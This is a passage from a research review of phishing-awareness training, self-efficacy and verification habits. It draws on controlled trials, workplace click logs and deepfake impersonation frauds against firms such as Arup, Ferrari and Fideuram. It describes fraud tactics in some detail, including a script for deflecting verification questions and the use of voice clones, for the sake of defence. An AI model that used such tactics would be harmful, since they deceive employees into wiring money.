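Supporters of the games have accepted part of this criticism. In *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, Leder, Schellinger and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that the games may affect how people judge real news and that the benefits fade quickly without exercises to strengthen memory. Their answer is to add practice with feedback. The team includes Roozenbeek and van der Linden, who developed *Bad News*. The debate continues, and *Inoculation Theory As A Design Approach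 To Game-Based Misinformation Interventions* lists contributions from as late as 2026.

None of these experiments measured both confidence and discrimination. Graham and colleagues dropped the confidence ratings, and Basol and colleagues had too few true posts to test discrimination. If both sets of results hold, players become more confident in their judgements without becoming more accurate. Phishing training could have the same effect, and a trial that used only fake messages would not detect it.

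Extra suspicion does less harm when people report a message than when they delete it. A genuine email reported to the IT team by mistake takes a few minutes to check, and the sender still gets an answer. Early reports also help colleagues, and in the university trial several people reported the second and third tests within a minute of receiving them. The workshops may therefore have been worthwhile even if they only made people more willing to report.

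### Courses written by AI

Trials that include genuine emails show that phishing training can do more than raise suspicion. In *Improving Phishing Resilience with AI-Generated Training*, Greco, Desolda and colleagues (2025) tested courses written entirely by OpenAI's o3-mini language model. In two experiments, 480 people recruited online sorted 12 emails, took a course and then sorted 12 different emails. Half of each set was phishing. The courses let people explore a sample attack, gave advice on defences and ended with practice emails and immediate feedback.

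The first experiment, with 80 people, compared four ways of instructing the model and found no reliable difference between them. The second gave 400 people a 9- or 18-minute course that was either generic or tailored to their personality, emotional intelligence and susceptibility to persuasion. Across the four versions, the share of phishing emails that people caught rose from about 74% to 86%. Accuracy on genuine emails, inferred from the published figures, also rose from about 69% to 73%. These changes correspond to an increase in d′ from about 1.1 to 1.7 and a shift in c from about −0.1 to −0.2. People became slightly more suspicious, but most of the change was an improvement in telling phishing from genuine mail.

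Greco and colleagues did not include an untrained group, so some of the gain may come from practice with the test. They argue that the second set of emails was new and that the gain was too large for practice to explain. Both points are reasonable, but the two sets covered the same six topics at the same levels of difficulty, and the course included exercises in the same format.

Greco and colleagues also conclude that longer courses improve accuracy, but their evidence is weak. People who took the long course were about 3 percentage points more accurate than the others before training and about 2 points more accurate afterwards. Tailoring didn't help either. Accuracy rose least with the long tailored course (5 points) and most with the long generic one (11 points), though chance could account for the difference. For employers, these results suggest that a short, generic course may be nearly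 as good, and a language model can rewrite one cheaply when attacks change.

The experiments didn't measure self-efficacy or confidence, but participants rated how interesting and useful the course was and how much they thought it had improved their skills. People with favourable attitudes to advertising gave higher ratings on all six questions, yet they judged emails less accurately before and after the course. Conscientious people also rated the course more highly, but neither trait predicted how much people improved. The people who feel a course has helped them may therefore not be the ones it helped most.

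Trials that do measure confidence have their own gaps. Winokur and colleagues measured confidence only after training everyone, so their results can't show whether training changed it. *Enhancing User Resilience Against AI-Augmented Phishing* (2026) describes a pilot trial that randomly assigned 51 students to an AI training system, a commercial course from Mimecast or no training. After 30 minutes of learning, they took a 25-question multiple-choice quiz. A quiz like this tests what people know about phishing, which may differ from how they would respond to a convincing email weeks later.

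### How long trained skill lasts

Reinheimer, Aldag and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of phishing awareness and education over time*, followed a training programme for a year at a German state surveying office. All staff had to attend a three- to four-hour tutorial on general security, phishing and passwords. Volunteers then judged 20 email screenshots, half of them phishing. Different employees took the test at each point, so earlier practice did not raise anyone's score in the main comparison.

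The tutorial nearly doubled sensitivity, and the share of phishing emails that people identified rose from 62% to 80%. The response criterion did not change significantly, so people had become more skilled and not just more suspicious. After four months, about half the gain was gone, but people still did significantly better than before the tutorial. At six and eight months, the difference was no longer significant.

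The table adds a hypothetical employee who is 86% confident in her judgements right after the tutorial and stays that confident. The accuracy figures assume a neutral criterion.

| Time of test | People tested | d′ | Expected accuracy | Her overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tutorial | 72 | 1.11 | 71% | Not applicable |
| Straight after | 35 | 2.13 | 86% | 0 points |
| After four months | 34 | 1.60 | 79% | 7 points |
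| If the whole gain fades | Not applicable | 1.11 | 71% | 15 points |

Reinheimer and colleagues did not ask about confidence, so it is unknown whether confidence lasts while skill fades. In the university trial, self-efficacy had not fallen significantly a week after the workshops, but a week is too short to tell. Employees seem likely to be somewhat overconfident, since they get little feedback.

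The cutoff between four and six months is also less definite than it looks. With groups this small, d′ had to be about 0.44 above its starting level for the improvement to be significant, and the gain at four months was 0.49. A slight further decline would have made the result non-significant, even if people had kept much of what they had learned. Berens, Dimitrova and colleagues, in *Phishing awareness and education*, still found a significant improvement at five months, so they recommend a reminder closer to six months than four.

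The test measured a fairly narrow skill. Participants could recognise most of the phishing emails only from the address behind a link or the type of an attached file. The screenshots showed the mouse already resting on the link and the address visible, so participants had to read the address correctly but did not have to remember to look for it. This skill should remain useful against AI-written email, but it won't help with a cloned voice or a message without a link or attachment.

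Reinheimer and colleagues also excluded 26 people who admitted using the internet or other sources to answer. That makes sense in a test of unaided detection, and they note that seeking help is very useful in real life. But the exclusion removed the participants who came closest to verifying a message, by looking something up before deciding.

Six months after the tutorial, four other groups of employees each saw a different reminder and took the test immediately afterwards. The groups that saw a video, a set of interactive examples or a full text all did significantly better than staff had before the tutorial, with sensitivity (d′) between about 1.6 and 1.8. The group that saw a shortened text with only the detection advice did not do significantly better. The full text and the interactive examples also made people more suspicious. With the interactive examples, the criterion moved from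 0.12 to −0.43, perhaps because both example emails were phishing. The video did not shift the criterion significantly.

Another six months later, people who had seen one of the three successful reminders still had a d′ between about 1.8 and 2.0. This is encouraging, but it comes from only 12 to 17 people per group, all of whom had volunteered for a second test and could be matched to their earlier answers. Practice with the test probably doesn't explain the result, since 20 people who took it twice without a reminder showed no significant improvement over the starting level. Although the text did about as well at twelve months, Reinheimer and colleagues recommend the video and the interactive examples. The surveying office decided to send both to all its staff every six months.

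## Phishing tests and training records from workplaces

The volunteers in Reinheimer and colleagues' study knew they were being tested. Simulated phishing tests at work arrive unannounced, so logs of who clicks, enters a password or reports the message are better evidence than any quiz of whether people keep resisting phishing. To learn whether self-efficacy plays any part, researchers also have to ask the same people how capable they feel of resisting it, and very few have.

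### Studies that recorded both beliefs and clicks

Wright and Marett (2010), in *The Influence of Experiential and Dispositional Factors in Phishing*, ran an early field study in which each participant received a phishing email asking for information they weren't supposed to give out. Four behavioural factors were associated with a tendency to be deceived. The traits they examined included computer self-efficacy, a person's belief that she can use computers well. This is only loosely related to detection self-efficacy, since someone can be rightly confident with spreadsheets but unable to tell a fake email from a real one. It has even less to do with calling someone back to verify a request. Because each participant was tested with only one email, the study also can't show who would consistently resist phishing.

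For a master's thesis at Tallinn University of Technology, *Human-Centered Phishing Detection*, Pavlica (2025) sent 430 simulated phishing emails to staff at four companies, with a different story for each company. Staff at the logistics firm were told to install a new remote-access app, for example, and staff at the music company were offered free concert tickets. Within 24 hours, 46% had clicked and 25% had entered their login details or other sensitive information. Separately, 108 people answered a questionnaire that included six items on self-efficacy.

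Self-efficacy did not predict clicking (p = .826). Each extra point on the five-point scale went with about 11% lower odds of a click, but the true effect could be anywhere from 70% lower odds to odds more than two and a half times as high. The main problem is the questionnaire, whose six items had a Cronbach's alpha of .08. This statistic measures how consistently people answer the items on a scale, and researchers usually want at least .70. At .08, a person's answer to one item gave almost no clue to their answers to the others. If the true correlation between self-efficacy and clicking were .50, the correlation measured with this scale would be about .14, and a study of 108 people would have roughly a 30% chance of detecting it. Pavlica suspects that the wording was partly responsible, since many respondents were answering in a second language.

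The click data are doubtful too. Pavlica describes the survey as simultaneous with the test in one place and as a follow-up in another, so it isn't clear which came first. The survey and the test were both anonymous, so it's hard to see how anyone matched a person's answers to her click. Pavlica also says the respondents' click rates by job group (21% for IT staff, 48% for non-IT staff) came from a model that reflects "likely real-world trends". If the regression used the same modelled clicks, it isn't evidence of how these employees behaved.

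*Cognitive Dissonance–Based Priming Intervention*, by Yeng, Fauzi and colleagues, rightly measured self-efficacy before the phishing test. Staff at a large Norwegian hospital answered questions about their security beliefs, and the hospital then sent everyone the test. One version of the questionnaire also contained a message meant to provoke cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when they act against their own beliefs. Of about 830 staff, only 82 completed either version. Among those with usable click data, 14 of the 32 who had read the message clicked (44%), compared with 22 of the 34 who had answered the plain version (65%) and 53% of the 753 who had answered neither.

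The three rates did not differ significantly (p = .22). Between the two questionnaire groups alone, the message could have had any effect from lowering the click rate by 44 percentage points to raising it by 3. Yeng and colleagues tested whether the message changed people's beliefs and clicking, but not whether people with higher self-efficacy clicked less. With 66 people and several unreliable scales, they would have had little chance of detecting such a relationship.

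The university trial by Chen and colleagues therefore remains the best study of this kind, but it recorded too few clicks to test whether self-efficacy prevents them.

### What large studies of training found

Much larger studies have compared the behaviour of trained and untrained staff without measuring their beliefs. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, worked with a company that employs more than 56,000 people in logistics, finance, transport and IT. Over 15 months, the company sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 randomly chosen employees. Whenever they fell for one, half of the employees saw a training page that explained what had happened, pointed out the cues they had missed and offered a video and quizzes. The other half saw no training page.

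The group with the training page did worse. They clicked 3,593 times, against 3,087 in the other group, or about 6.1% of emails against 5.2%, a difference of less than one percentage point. They also took the dangerous next step, such as entering a password or enabling macros in an attachment, 2,730 times against 2,155. Assignment was random and the groups were large, so these differences are unlikely to be due to chance. But nobody had to read the page, so the result is evidence against offering training at that moment and doesn't show what people would do if they had studied it.

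Lain and colleagues looked for a reason in a questionnaire that 151 of 1,000 invited employees completed. Of those who remembered the training page, 43% agreed that seeing it made them feel safe, and 40% that the company was protecting them from bad emails. They may have taken the page as proof that someone else was catching the dangerous messages, but the sample is small and this explanation is tentative. Neither statement measures self-efficacy, since both concern the company's protection rather than the employee's own ability.

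Warnings worked far better than training in the same experiment. The third of participants who saw no warning on the test emails clicked 3,964 times. The third who saw a short warning clicked 1,427 times, and the third who saw a detailed one listing reasons for suspicion clicked 1,289 times. But the company put warnings only on its own test emails, so some staff may have learned that a warning meant a test. Warnings that also appeared on genuine mail would probably work less well.

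*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports an eight-month randomised experiment at UC San Diego Health, a hospital system, in which more than 19,500 employees received ten simulated phishing campaigns. The researchers found no significant relationship between having recently completed the annual security course and failing a test. Training delivered after a failed test reduced failures by just 1.7%, according to Witts, in *Phishing Training Falls Short*. Dameff and Mirian's (2025) conference slides, *Pwning Phishing Training Through Scientific Lure Crafting*, list the little time people spent on the training among the study's lessons. The experiment is the most persuasive of the negative results because of its size and design, and because the researchers had no training product to sell. UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity training programs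 don't prevent employees from falling for phishing scams* lists among the funders a university programme for reducing insurance losses, which would have benefited from training that worked.

Rozema and Davis randomly assigned staff at a US financial technology firm to video lectures with a quiz, the same lectures plus interactive exercises, or no training until the study was over. Each of the 12,511 people who finished then received one test email within three months.

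| Group | People | Clicked | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lectures | 6,023 | 10.6% | 9.5% |
| Lectures and exercises | 6,026 | 10.4% | 9.9% |
| No training | 462 | 9.8% | 8.9% |

Neither difference was significant, but the company's compliance rules kept the untrained group very small. The data are compatible with training that cut clicks by about 2 percentage points or raised them by about 3.5, so the study can't rule out a benefit as small as the one Ho and colleagues found. In an earlier poster with about 4,000 people, *Does Phishing Training Work?*, Rozema and Davis (2025) wrote that interactive training raised reporting by 37% over the control group. In the full study, the rise was about 11% and not significant.

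In one contrary result from the full study, training seemed to reduce clicks on the hardest emails by more than 9 points relative to its effect on easy ones, where trained staff clicked somewhat more. Rozema and Davis report the overall test of this pattern as not significant, but its p-value is .014, which researchers would normally count as significant. The result would matter a great deal if it held, because the hard emails are the most like good AI-written phishing. But if the untrained group received the same mix of emails as everyone else, only about 170 of them got a hard one.

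### People who click again

Some employees repeatedly fall for phishing tests. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* examines whether they are more susceptible to begin with or whether the first click makes the second more likely, using records of 19,341 university staff and 17 test campaigns between 2016 and 2020. Of the people who clicked on one test, 20.0% clicked on the next one they received, compared with 9.3% of those who hadn't. Every click led to a training page.

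The study used statistical adjustments to separate the effect of clicking from lasting differences between employees. It estimated that clicking and then seeing a training page raised the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points, out of a raw gap of nearly 11 points between employees who had clicked and those who hadn't. At the low end, lasting differences between employees would explain almost all of the gap, while at the high end the click would explain about two thirds of it. The whole range is above zero, although the page was meant to reduce clicking. Everyone who clicked saw a page, so the data can't show whether people would have done better or worse without one.

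The tendency to click again largely disappeared when the page appealed to emotion, gave people a simple rule, or urged them to report suspicious messages. It grew slightly stronger when the page showed the email with its cues marked, which matters for courses that teach cues. But each page belonged to a single campaign, so the comparison rests on 17 pages and can't fully separate the effect of a page's design from that of the email that led to it. People who engaged with the page also clicked again more often than those who dismissed it. The proposed explanation is that a click without consequences emboldens people, which resembles Lain and colleagues' idea of a false sense of security.

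### Training is not self-efficacy

None of these four large studies measured self-efficacy, so they tested training but not Bandura's model. If a course doesn't change clicking, click logs can't show whether it failed to raise people's self-efficacy, raised it to no effect, or raised their detection self-efficacy without improving their skill, so that extra confidence cancelled out extra care.

The usual programme also follows Bandura's recommendations poorly. People who click on a fake message experience failure and then get written advice as training, while those who delete it normally don't learn that they succeeded.

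In one part of Lain and colleagues' experiment, the company told some employees whenever they had correctly reported a malicious email, and told others only when they had reported a genuine one by mistake. Employees who were told about their correct reports went on to report more. The comparison somewhat overstates the effect, because the second group also included employees who were eligible for positive feedback but had reported only genuine emails, and these were probably weaker reporters to begin with. The positive feedback is still the closest thing in these records to mastery experience at work, and it concerns reporting, which an employee can do without being sure that a message is fake.

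### Why click rate is a poor measure

Most employers judge a programme by the share of staff who click, which depends heavily on the message. Witts reports that the least effective email in the hospital study caught 1.8% of recipients and the most effective caught 30%. Suppose a company sends tests that are four-fifths hard and one-fifth easy, and its staff click at the rates Rozema and Davis found, 15% for hard emails and 7% for easy ones. Its click rate will be 13.4%. If it reverses the mix the following year, the rate will fall by more than a third, to 8.6%, with no change in anyone's behaviour. Rozema and Davis point out that a firm with a target of about 2% can reach it by choosing easy emails.

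People who don't click on a test email haven't always decided against it. In Pavlica's test, 43% of people did nothing, and some of them may never have seen the email. Only 13% of the music company's staff clicked, compared with 55% at the gas company, but far fewer of them had opened the message (32% compared with 72%). Rozema and Davis warn that security programs may follow links automatically, which registers clicks that no person made, and that staff who phone the help desk instead of using the official button are not counted in the reports.

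A click is also only the first step of an attack. In Pavlica's data, about half of the people who clicked went on to enter their details, from 40% at the music company to 72% at the gas company. An organisation where people back out at the login page or report the email is better protected than its click rate suggests. Rozema and Davis compared the times of the first report and the first click for 17 of their test emails, and the report came first for nine of them. A security team that acted quickly on those reports could have removed the emails from other inboxes before anyone clicked.

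Repeated testing may also make staff better at recognising tests but no better at recognising attacks. Pistachio's *A Year of Phishing Behaviour in SMB and Mid-Market Organisations* emphasises this risk. Pistachio sells phishing simulations that adapt to each user, so it gains if employers distrust programmes that reuse the same templates. Its argument is plausible, but there is less evidence for it than for the other problems. In the university records, people who had clicked on one test were more likely to click on the next if it used similar persuasion, the opposite of what would be expected if they had learned the pattern. They may still have learned to recognise particular layouts or senders, which the similarity measure would not capture.

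Pistachio's data come from 2.47 million simulated attacks on 1,288 small and mid-sized organisations between June 2025 and May 2026. The findings cover only the 648 organisations (123,692 users) with a complete year of records, so they exclude any employer that gave up on the programme halfway. Clicks and leaked credentials rose until about six months into a programme and then fell. Pogorelec (2026) adds in *Companies may be measuring phishing resilience the wrong way* that the figures for three, six, nine and twelve months come from overlapping but different groups of people, so they don't show individuals improving.

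From the six-month peak to twelve months, clicks fell by 27% and credential leaks by 41%, but reports also fell, by 19%. Pistachio emphasises that at twelve months people reported tests nearly twice as often as they clicked on them, up from 1.3 times at three months. The ratio rose in the second half of the year even though reports fell, because clicks fell more. The number of tests per person also fell by 20%, from 3.5 at six months to 2.8 at twelve. If the rates count people and not messages, the drop in tests alone could explain the fall in reports and most of the fall in clicks. The fall in credential leaks is too large to explain this way, and is the most encouraging figure in the data.

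### Refusing for months

Employers usually publish the click rate for a single campaign, but whether people keep rejecting phishing is better measured by how many fail at least once over repeated campaigns. Three of these sources include that figure.

| Source | Period | Tests per person | Failed at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lain and colleagues | 15 months | 8 | 32% clicked, 25% took the dangerous next step |
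| Ho and colleagues | 8 months | Up to 10 | 56% |
| Pistachio | 12 months | Varied | 26% to 41% clicked, depending on department |

Participants in the study by Lain and colleagues clicked on 5.7% of the fake emails they received. If everyone had run the same independent risk on each email, as the simple calculation of repeated exposure assumes, 37% would have clicked at least once and 7% at least twice. The actual figures were 32% and 10%, so failures were somewhat concentrated in a group of repeat clickers. But finding those people would not come close to solving a company's problem, because more than two thirds of the people who clicked did so only once. Two thirds of the participants had a warning on every fake email, so the totals would have been higher without the warnings.

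People's jobs and technical knowledge protected them only a little. In Pistachio's *The Phishing Behaviour Report 2026* (2026), design departments did best and construction departments worst, and 29% of IT staff clicked on at least one test during the year. Among Lain and colleagues' participants, people who used a computer every day for one specialised program, such as branch staff, were the most vulnerable, more so than people who hardly used a computer. These employees may use email routinely enough to feel comfortable with it without seeing much variety.

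The records offer little evidence on whether the benefits of training fade, mainly because they show so little benefit. If the hospital system's annual course had worked and then worn off, people who had taken it recently should have done better than those who had taken it long before, but they did not. Rozema and Davis sent each person only one email, so they couldn't follow anyone over time. Reinheimer and colleagues' tutorial did improve people's skill, and that gain faded over several months.

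Reporting lasted better. Lain and colleagues saw no sign that employees tired of it over 15 months, and reports rose when two new test emails went out near the end. In the university records, people who had reported one test reported the next 43% of the time, compared with 4% for those who hadn't. As with clicking, much of this gap probably reflects lasting differences between people. Still, a minority of staff seem to have a habit of reporting that lasts without much encouragement.

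All of these tests were emails, and most resembled mass phishing more than impersonation of a particular person. The company studied by Lain and colleagues had planned a test message posing as the chief executive, but cancelled it because it caused so much confusion among staff.

### The case for the programmes

Companies that sell training report much better results. KnowBe4 (2025) analysed 67.7 million simulated phishing emails sent to 14.5 million users. Before training, 33.1% of staff were susceptible, and after a year or more of training the rate was 86% lower, or under 5%. But the figures include no untrained group for comparison. Organisations that stay with a programme for a year may also differ from those that start one, and staff may learn what the tests look like. The choice of emails also affects the failure rate. In the hospital study, switching from the most effective phishing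 email to the least effective would have cut failures by 94% without any training. KnowBe4's customers may have learned something, but we can't tell from these figures how much of the fall is due to learning.

Other defenders accept the negative results and blame the training. Proofpoint, which sells such training, argues that research on learning would have predicted the hospital study's findings. The argument has some merit, since people who leave a page within moments are unlikely to learn from it, and heise's *Improvement of only 1.7 percent* reports that few employees completed the training. According to the University of Chicago's *New study reveals gaps in common types of cybersecurity training*, those who did complete an interactive session were less likely to fail later tests. But they chose to finish it, and careful people are probably more likely both to finish a course and to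 avoid a bad link. Witts reports that Dameff and Mirian raise this possibility themselves. Rozema and Davis's result is consistent with this explanation, since they randomly assigned compulsory interactive exercises and found no clear gain.

The objection limits what the negative studies prove. HR Reporter's *Cybersecurity training fails to stop phishing* quotes the hospital researchers warning against relying on training "as commonly deployed today", which leaves open whether better training could work. *Why security awareness training doesn't work* (Geller, 2025) opens with the broader claim that research shows phishing simulations and educational webinars are ineffective. That claim goes further than the data, which come mostly from optional pages shown after a click and from standard annual courses. The half-day tutorial at the surveying office and the workshops in Chen and colleagues'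 trial were more demanding, and both had some effect.

Employers also have reasons to run phishing tests even if the tests don't lower click rates. Some have no choice, because the rules for health care and other industries require security training. Tests also show which employees report suspicious emails. During the last five months of Lain and colleagues' experiment, employees' reports helped uncover 252 real phishing campaigns, and only about one or two reports a day needed a human decision. About 10% of reports of the test emails arrived within five minutes, so in a large company someone will usually raise the alarm early. A company can get this benefit even if many of its staff would fail a detection test, since it needs only a few people to report quickly.

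*Phishing your staff*, from CREST, a British centre for security research, makes the defence of phishing tests that comes closest to Bandura's ideas. It recommends giving staff feedback when they report a test, so that they can build on their successes. The test would then be a chance to practise rather than a trap, and Lain and colleagues' results suggest that such feedback could keep people reporting. Employers could also reward staff for checking a request, whether or not it turned out to be fake, and record how often they checked. None of these programmes did that, so their logs contain no data on verification, the behaviour most needed against a good impersonation.

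## Case reports of impersonation and the habit of checking

Unlike phishing logs, reports of individual frauds sometimes show whether anyone checked a request, because police, prosecutors and journalists try to reconstruct what the target noticed and whom they contacted.

### Arup and Ferrari

Early in 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, joined a video call with deepfakes of the firm's chief financial officer and other staff. He had been suspicious at first, but Fortune (2024) reports that he put his doubts aside and sent $25.6 million in 15 transfers. According to Dezeen, police said that seeing and hearing apparent colleagues had reassured him. He discovered the fraud when he raised the matter with headquarters. Arup's chief information officer later told the World Economic Forum (2025) that someone with very little technical skill can now copy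 a voice, an image or even a video.

The employee's first suspicion was right, but he dropped it after seeing faces on a call that the fraudsters had arranged, so his evidence came from the people he had reason to doubt. Contacting headquarters before the first transfer would probably have saved all the money. He also seems to have decided only once whether to trust the request. If he had had an independent 50% chance of checking before each transfer, the chance of 15 transfers going through unchecked would have been about 1 in 33,000.

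In July of the same year, a Ferrari executive received WhatsApp messages about a big acquisition, apparently from the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. Bloomberg News' *Ferrari Narrowly Dodges Deepfake Scam Simulating Deal-Hungry CEO* (2024) reports that they came from an unfamiliar number with a different profile picture. In the phone call that followed, the executive noticed slightly mechanical intonations in the caller's voice. He apologised, said he needed to identify the caller, and asked for the title of a book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier. The caller hung up, according to Fortune (2024).

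A better voice clone would not have helped the caller answer that question. But the executive asked it because the voice had already made him suspicious, so he relied on detection as well as verification. If the voice had been flawless, he might not have asked it.

### Fideuram and a New York investment bank

In February 2026, fraudsters took about €95 million from Fideuram, the private banking arm of Italy's largest bank, Intesa Sanpaolo. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) reports that Fideuram's chairman received a WhatsApp message, apparently from Intesa's chief executive, asking for urgent help with an overseas transaction. The fraudsters then phoned him to confirm the request, using a clone of a senior law firm partner's voice. According to Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026), the chairman knew the lawyer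 personally and thought the voice sounded right. The laboratory listeners who mistook clones for the real speaker were judging strangers' voices. This case is weak evidence that knowing the speaker doesn't protect people either.

Williams (2026), in *Stealing 100 million with a Whatsapp*, gives more detail and credits it to a Milan court's seizure decree. The account needs some caution, since Williams puts the missing money at €39.5 million and Reuters at €36 million. According to Williams, the chairman noticed that the message had not come from the number he had for the chief executive, but its familiar tone convinced him. The fraudsters had also written to the head of finance, posing as another chief executive, to say that the chairman would soon ask for urgent, confidential transfers. When the chairman did ask, his request seemed to confirm the message. The first transfer, of nearly €5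 million, left the same day, and ten more followed over the next two days.

If Williams is right, the chairman noticed the most useful cue in the exchange and could have exposed the fraud just by calling a number he already had. Better detection training could hardly have given him more to go on.

People later in the payment process stopped the transfers. Williams says a Portuguese bank that had received some of the money warned Fideuram on the third day, while Reuters' sources say Fideuram detected the irregularities itself. More than half of the money came back.

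A similar case in New York is at a much earlier stage. In November 2026, prosecutors there charged three people with impersonating executives and lawyers to steal money from companies around the world. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) gives the amount as $129 million. Brinsa points out in *Deepfakes Don't Wire Money* that the indictment uses the term "artificial intelligence" rather than the department's "super intelligence." No court has yet tested the charges.

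Prosecutors say the group sent accounting staff an email in the chief executive's name about a confidential deal, then cloned the executive's voice, and sometimes face, for a call. The fake executive referred the employee to a lawyer, played by another member of the group. The group used the names of real lawyers at large firms, so an employee who looked one up would have found a real person.

According to Brinsa, an employee at a New York investment bank believed the story in October 2024 and authorised a payment from which the group hoped to get about $2.85 million. The bank's back office stopped the payment, for reasons not given in the indictment. A month later, a bank in Rhode Island lost about $2.68 million to the same fraud. The targeted employees at both banks were deceived, so a difference in their self-efficacy can't explain why only one bank lost money.

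### What published cases leave out

Nobody measured self-efficacy in these cases. The Arup employee may have been very sure that he could recognise his colleagues, or he may have doubted himself and been afraid to question his superiors. Inferring the belief from the outcome, such as calling the Ferrari executive confident because he asked his question, would make self-efficacy explain every case after the fact.

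Refused attempts also rarely become public. A company that loses millions may have to tell the police, its auditors or its insurer, while an employee who hangs up on an impostor may tell nobody. The attempt on Ferrari became public through unnamed sources, and the company declined to comment. Fortune also mentions an elaborate but unsuccessful deepfake attempt on the advertising group WPP.

ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026) reports that the group in the New York case targeted thousands of companies over more than a year and a half. As a rough estimate, if each successful fraud brought in about $2.7 million, like the amounts at the two banks, the $129 million in proceeds would have come from about 48 frauds. With 2,000 targets, that would be a success rate of 2.4%. The average could be quite different, and many targets may have ignored the first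 email, but most evidently didn't pay. Information about why they didn't would be the best evidence available on what protects people, and almost none of it is public.

### Why the quality of the fake need not matter

Ringing back works against any kind of fake because a fraudster can control the message, the voice and the face, but usually not the real director's phone. A shared phrase, or a question like the one at Ferrari, tests what the caller knows, and cloning a voice doesn't give a fraudster that knowledge. With a second approver, the fraudster has to deceive two people, provided the second one checks independently.

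These checks lose much of their advantage if people make them only when something seems wrong. The employee in the worked example missed 20% of the older fakes and 31% of the newer, better ones. The table uses those miss rates to compare ringing back only when she is suspicious with ringing back routinely on payment requests. It assumes that a call always exposes a fake and that she pays whenever she doesn't ring.

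| When the clerk rings back | Older fakes that succeed | Better fakes that succeed | At least one loss in ten better fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only when a request seems suspicious | 20% | 31% | 98% |
| On 90% of payment requests, suspicious or not | 10% | 10% | 65% |
| On 99% of payment requests | 1% | 1% | 10% |

When someone routinely checks requests, better fakes make no difference, and the risk depends on how often they skip the check. Going from checking 90% of requests to 99% matters far more than any improvement in detection that the training trials achieved. It is also the hard part, because they have to keep checking through busy weeks and months of real requests.

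### Where checks break down

Checks fail when the fraudster controls the channel used for checking. Calling a number given in the suspicious email, or replying to a message from a hijacked account, leads back to the fraudster. The number has to come from somewhere the fraudster couldn't have altered, such as a staff directory or a contact saved before the request arrived.

Even then, insiders can corrupt the source. In a separate case, the U.S. Department of Justice alleges that the defendants hid an employee's 2020 departure from an American subsidiary's records and collected his salary until 2025. When human resources staff in Malaysia asked for an exit interview, the defendants allegedly found an impostor to give it. When the staff then asked for a video call, the impostor allegedly used an AI program to show the former employee's face. If AI can copy a face as well as a voice, moving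 from phone to video only adds a second detection test, like the one that misled the Arup employee. Still, the staff were right to want more than a voice, and asking for video was a sensible precaution a few years ago.

Shared phrases and personal questions also have weaknesses. An attacker who has read someone's mailbox may know which book the boss recommended, and software can now easily collect public details about most people. A grandparent who panics may forget to ask for the family's emergency phrase, and a caller can coax the phrase out of one relative to use on another. A phrase works best if people never put it in messages and ring back when the answer is wrong or missing.

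Pressure from above is probably the most common obstacle to checking. Reuters mentions a businessman who sent nearly €1 million abroad in 2025 after hearing a cloned voice of an Italian minister (the money was later recovered), and few people would ask a minister to prove who he is. Secrecy discourages checking just as effectively. In the New York case, prosecutors say that one defendant kept a handwritten script for calls in which he posed as a lawyer. If the employee asked whether anyone else had signed the confidentiality agreement, he was to say that the chief executive had expected the question and that nobody had yet. Brinsa observes that checking with a colleague could then feel like going around the boss.

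That line directly undermines verification self-efficacy because it makes calling the chief executive seem disloyal. A firm rule helps because the employee can say she isn't allowed to pay without ringing back, which is much less embarrassing than saying she doubts the caller. The rule has to bind senior people too, because letting a chairman waive it for a secret deal leaves open the route that fraudsters use.

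Checking also takes time. Suppose an accounts team gets 20 requests a week to pay a new account, and confirming each one by phone takes five minutes. That is 1,040 calls and about 87 hours a year. A firm could easily justify that time to avoid a $2.7 million loss. It is harder for the clerk to see the benefit, because if one request a year is fake, she hears "yes, that was me" 1,039 times, sometimes from someone who is annoyed.

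### Teaching people to check

The trials of phishing training recorded clicks, reports and quiz answers, so they give only indirect evidence about training people to verify. The most relevant result is that mindfulness training protected people's passwords better than extra rules for spotting phishing did. But an employee can be sure that she would check a request and still check it through the attacker's channel, as some of Kleitman and colleagues' students would have done by replying to the email or clicking its link. Training therefore has to teach employees which channel to use as well as give them the confidence to use it.

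Bandura advises giving plenty of help at first and then withdrawing it, which suggests how to teach the second part. The clerk could first practise with a colleague beside her and a caller who is in no hurry. Later callers would set a deadline, plead confidentiality or use the line from the lawyer's script, and she would handle the last ones alone. Some of the callers should be genuine. Whoever was calling, she would succeed by holding off and ringing the right number, so the practice wouldn't teach her to listen for a strange voice.

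Testing this wouldn't take a large trial. One group of staff would get the rule alone, a second would get the rule plus rehearsal, and a third would get neither. Months later, with managers' consent, the employer would stage calls and record who rang the directory number before acting. If 40% of one group and 60% of another checked, about 97 people in each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Measuring verification self-efficacy before the staged calls would show whether it predicted who checked. Comparing the first two groups would show whether rehearsal adds anything, though it couldn't fully separate the effect of the belief from that of the skill that comes with it.

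### Help desks, colleagues and AI scam checkers

Bandura distinguishes three ways people get what they want: acting themselves, getting someone with the right knowledge or resources to act for them (proxy agency), and acting together. Proxy efficacy is a person's confidence that someone else can act effectively on their behalf, and collective efficacy is the corresponding belief about acting together.

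An employee who forwards an odd email to the help desk is using a proxy, one that can see mail to the whole company when she can see only her own. But an answer that takes two days is little help if the payment is due in an hour. Being willing to ask for help also doesn't guarantee that she will ask, since willingness did not predict reports in Chen and colleagues' trial. Attackers can also target the help desk by sounding like an employee and asking for a password reset, so its staff need the same rule about known numbers as the accounts team.

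Proxy efficacy can also be too high. Some employees in Lain and colleagues' study felt protected by the training page, which is close to an example of this. That feeling may explain why staff who could see the page clicked slightly more often, though this is a guess. If it does, trusting the proxy made people less careful.

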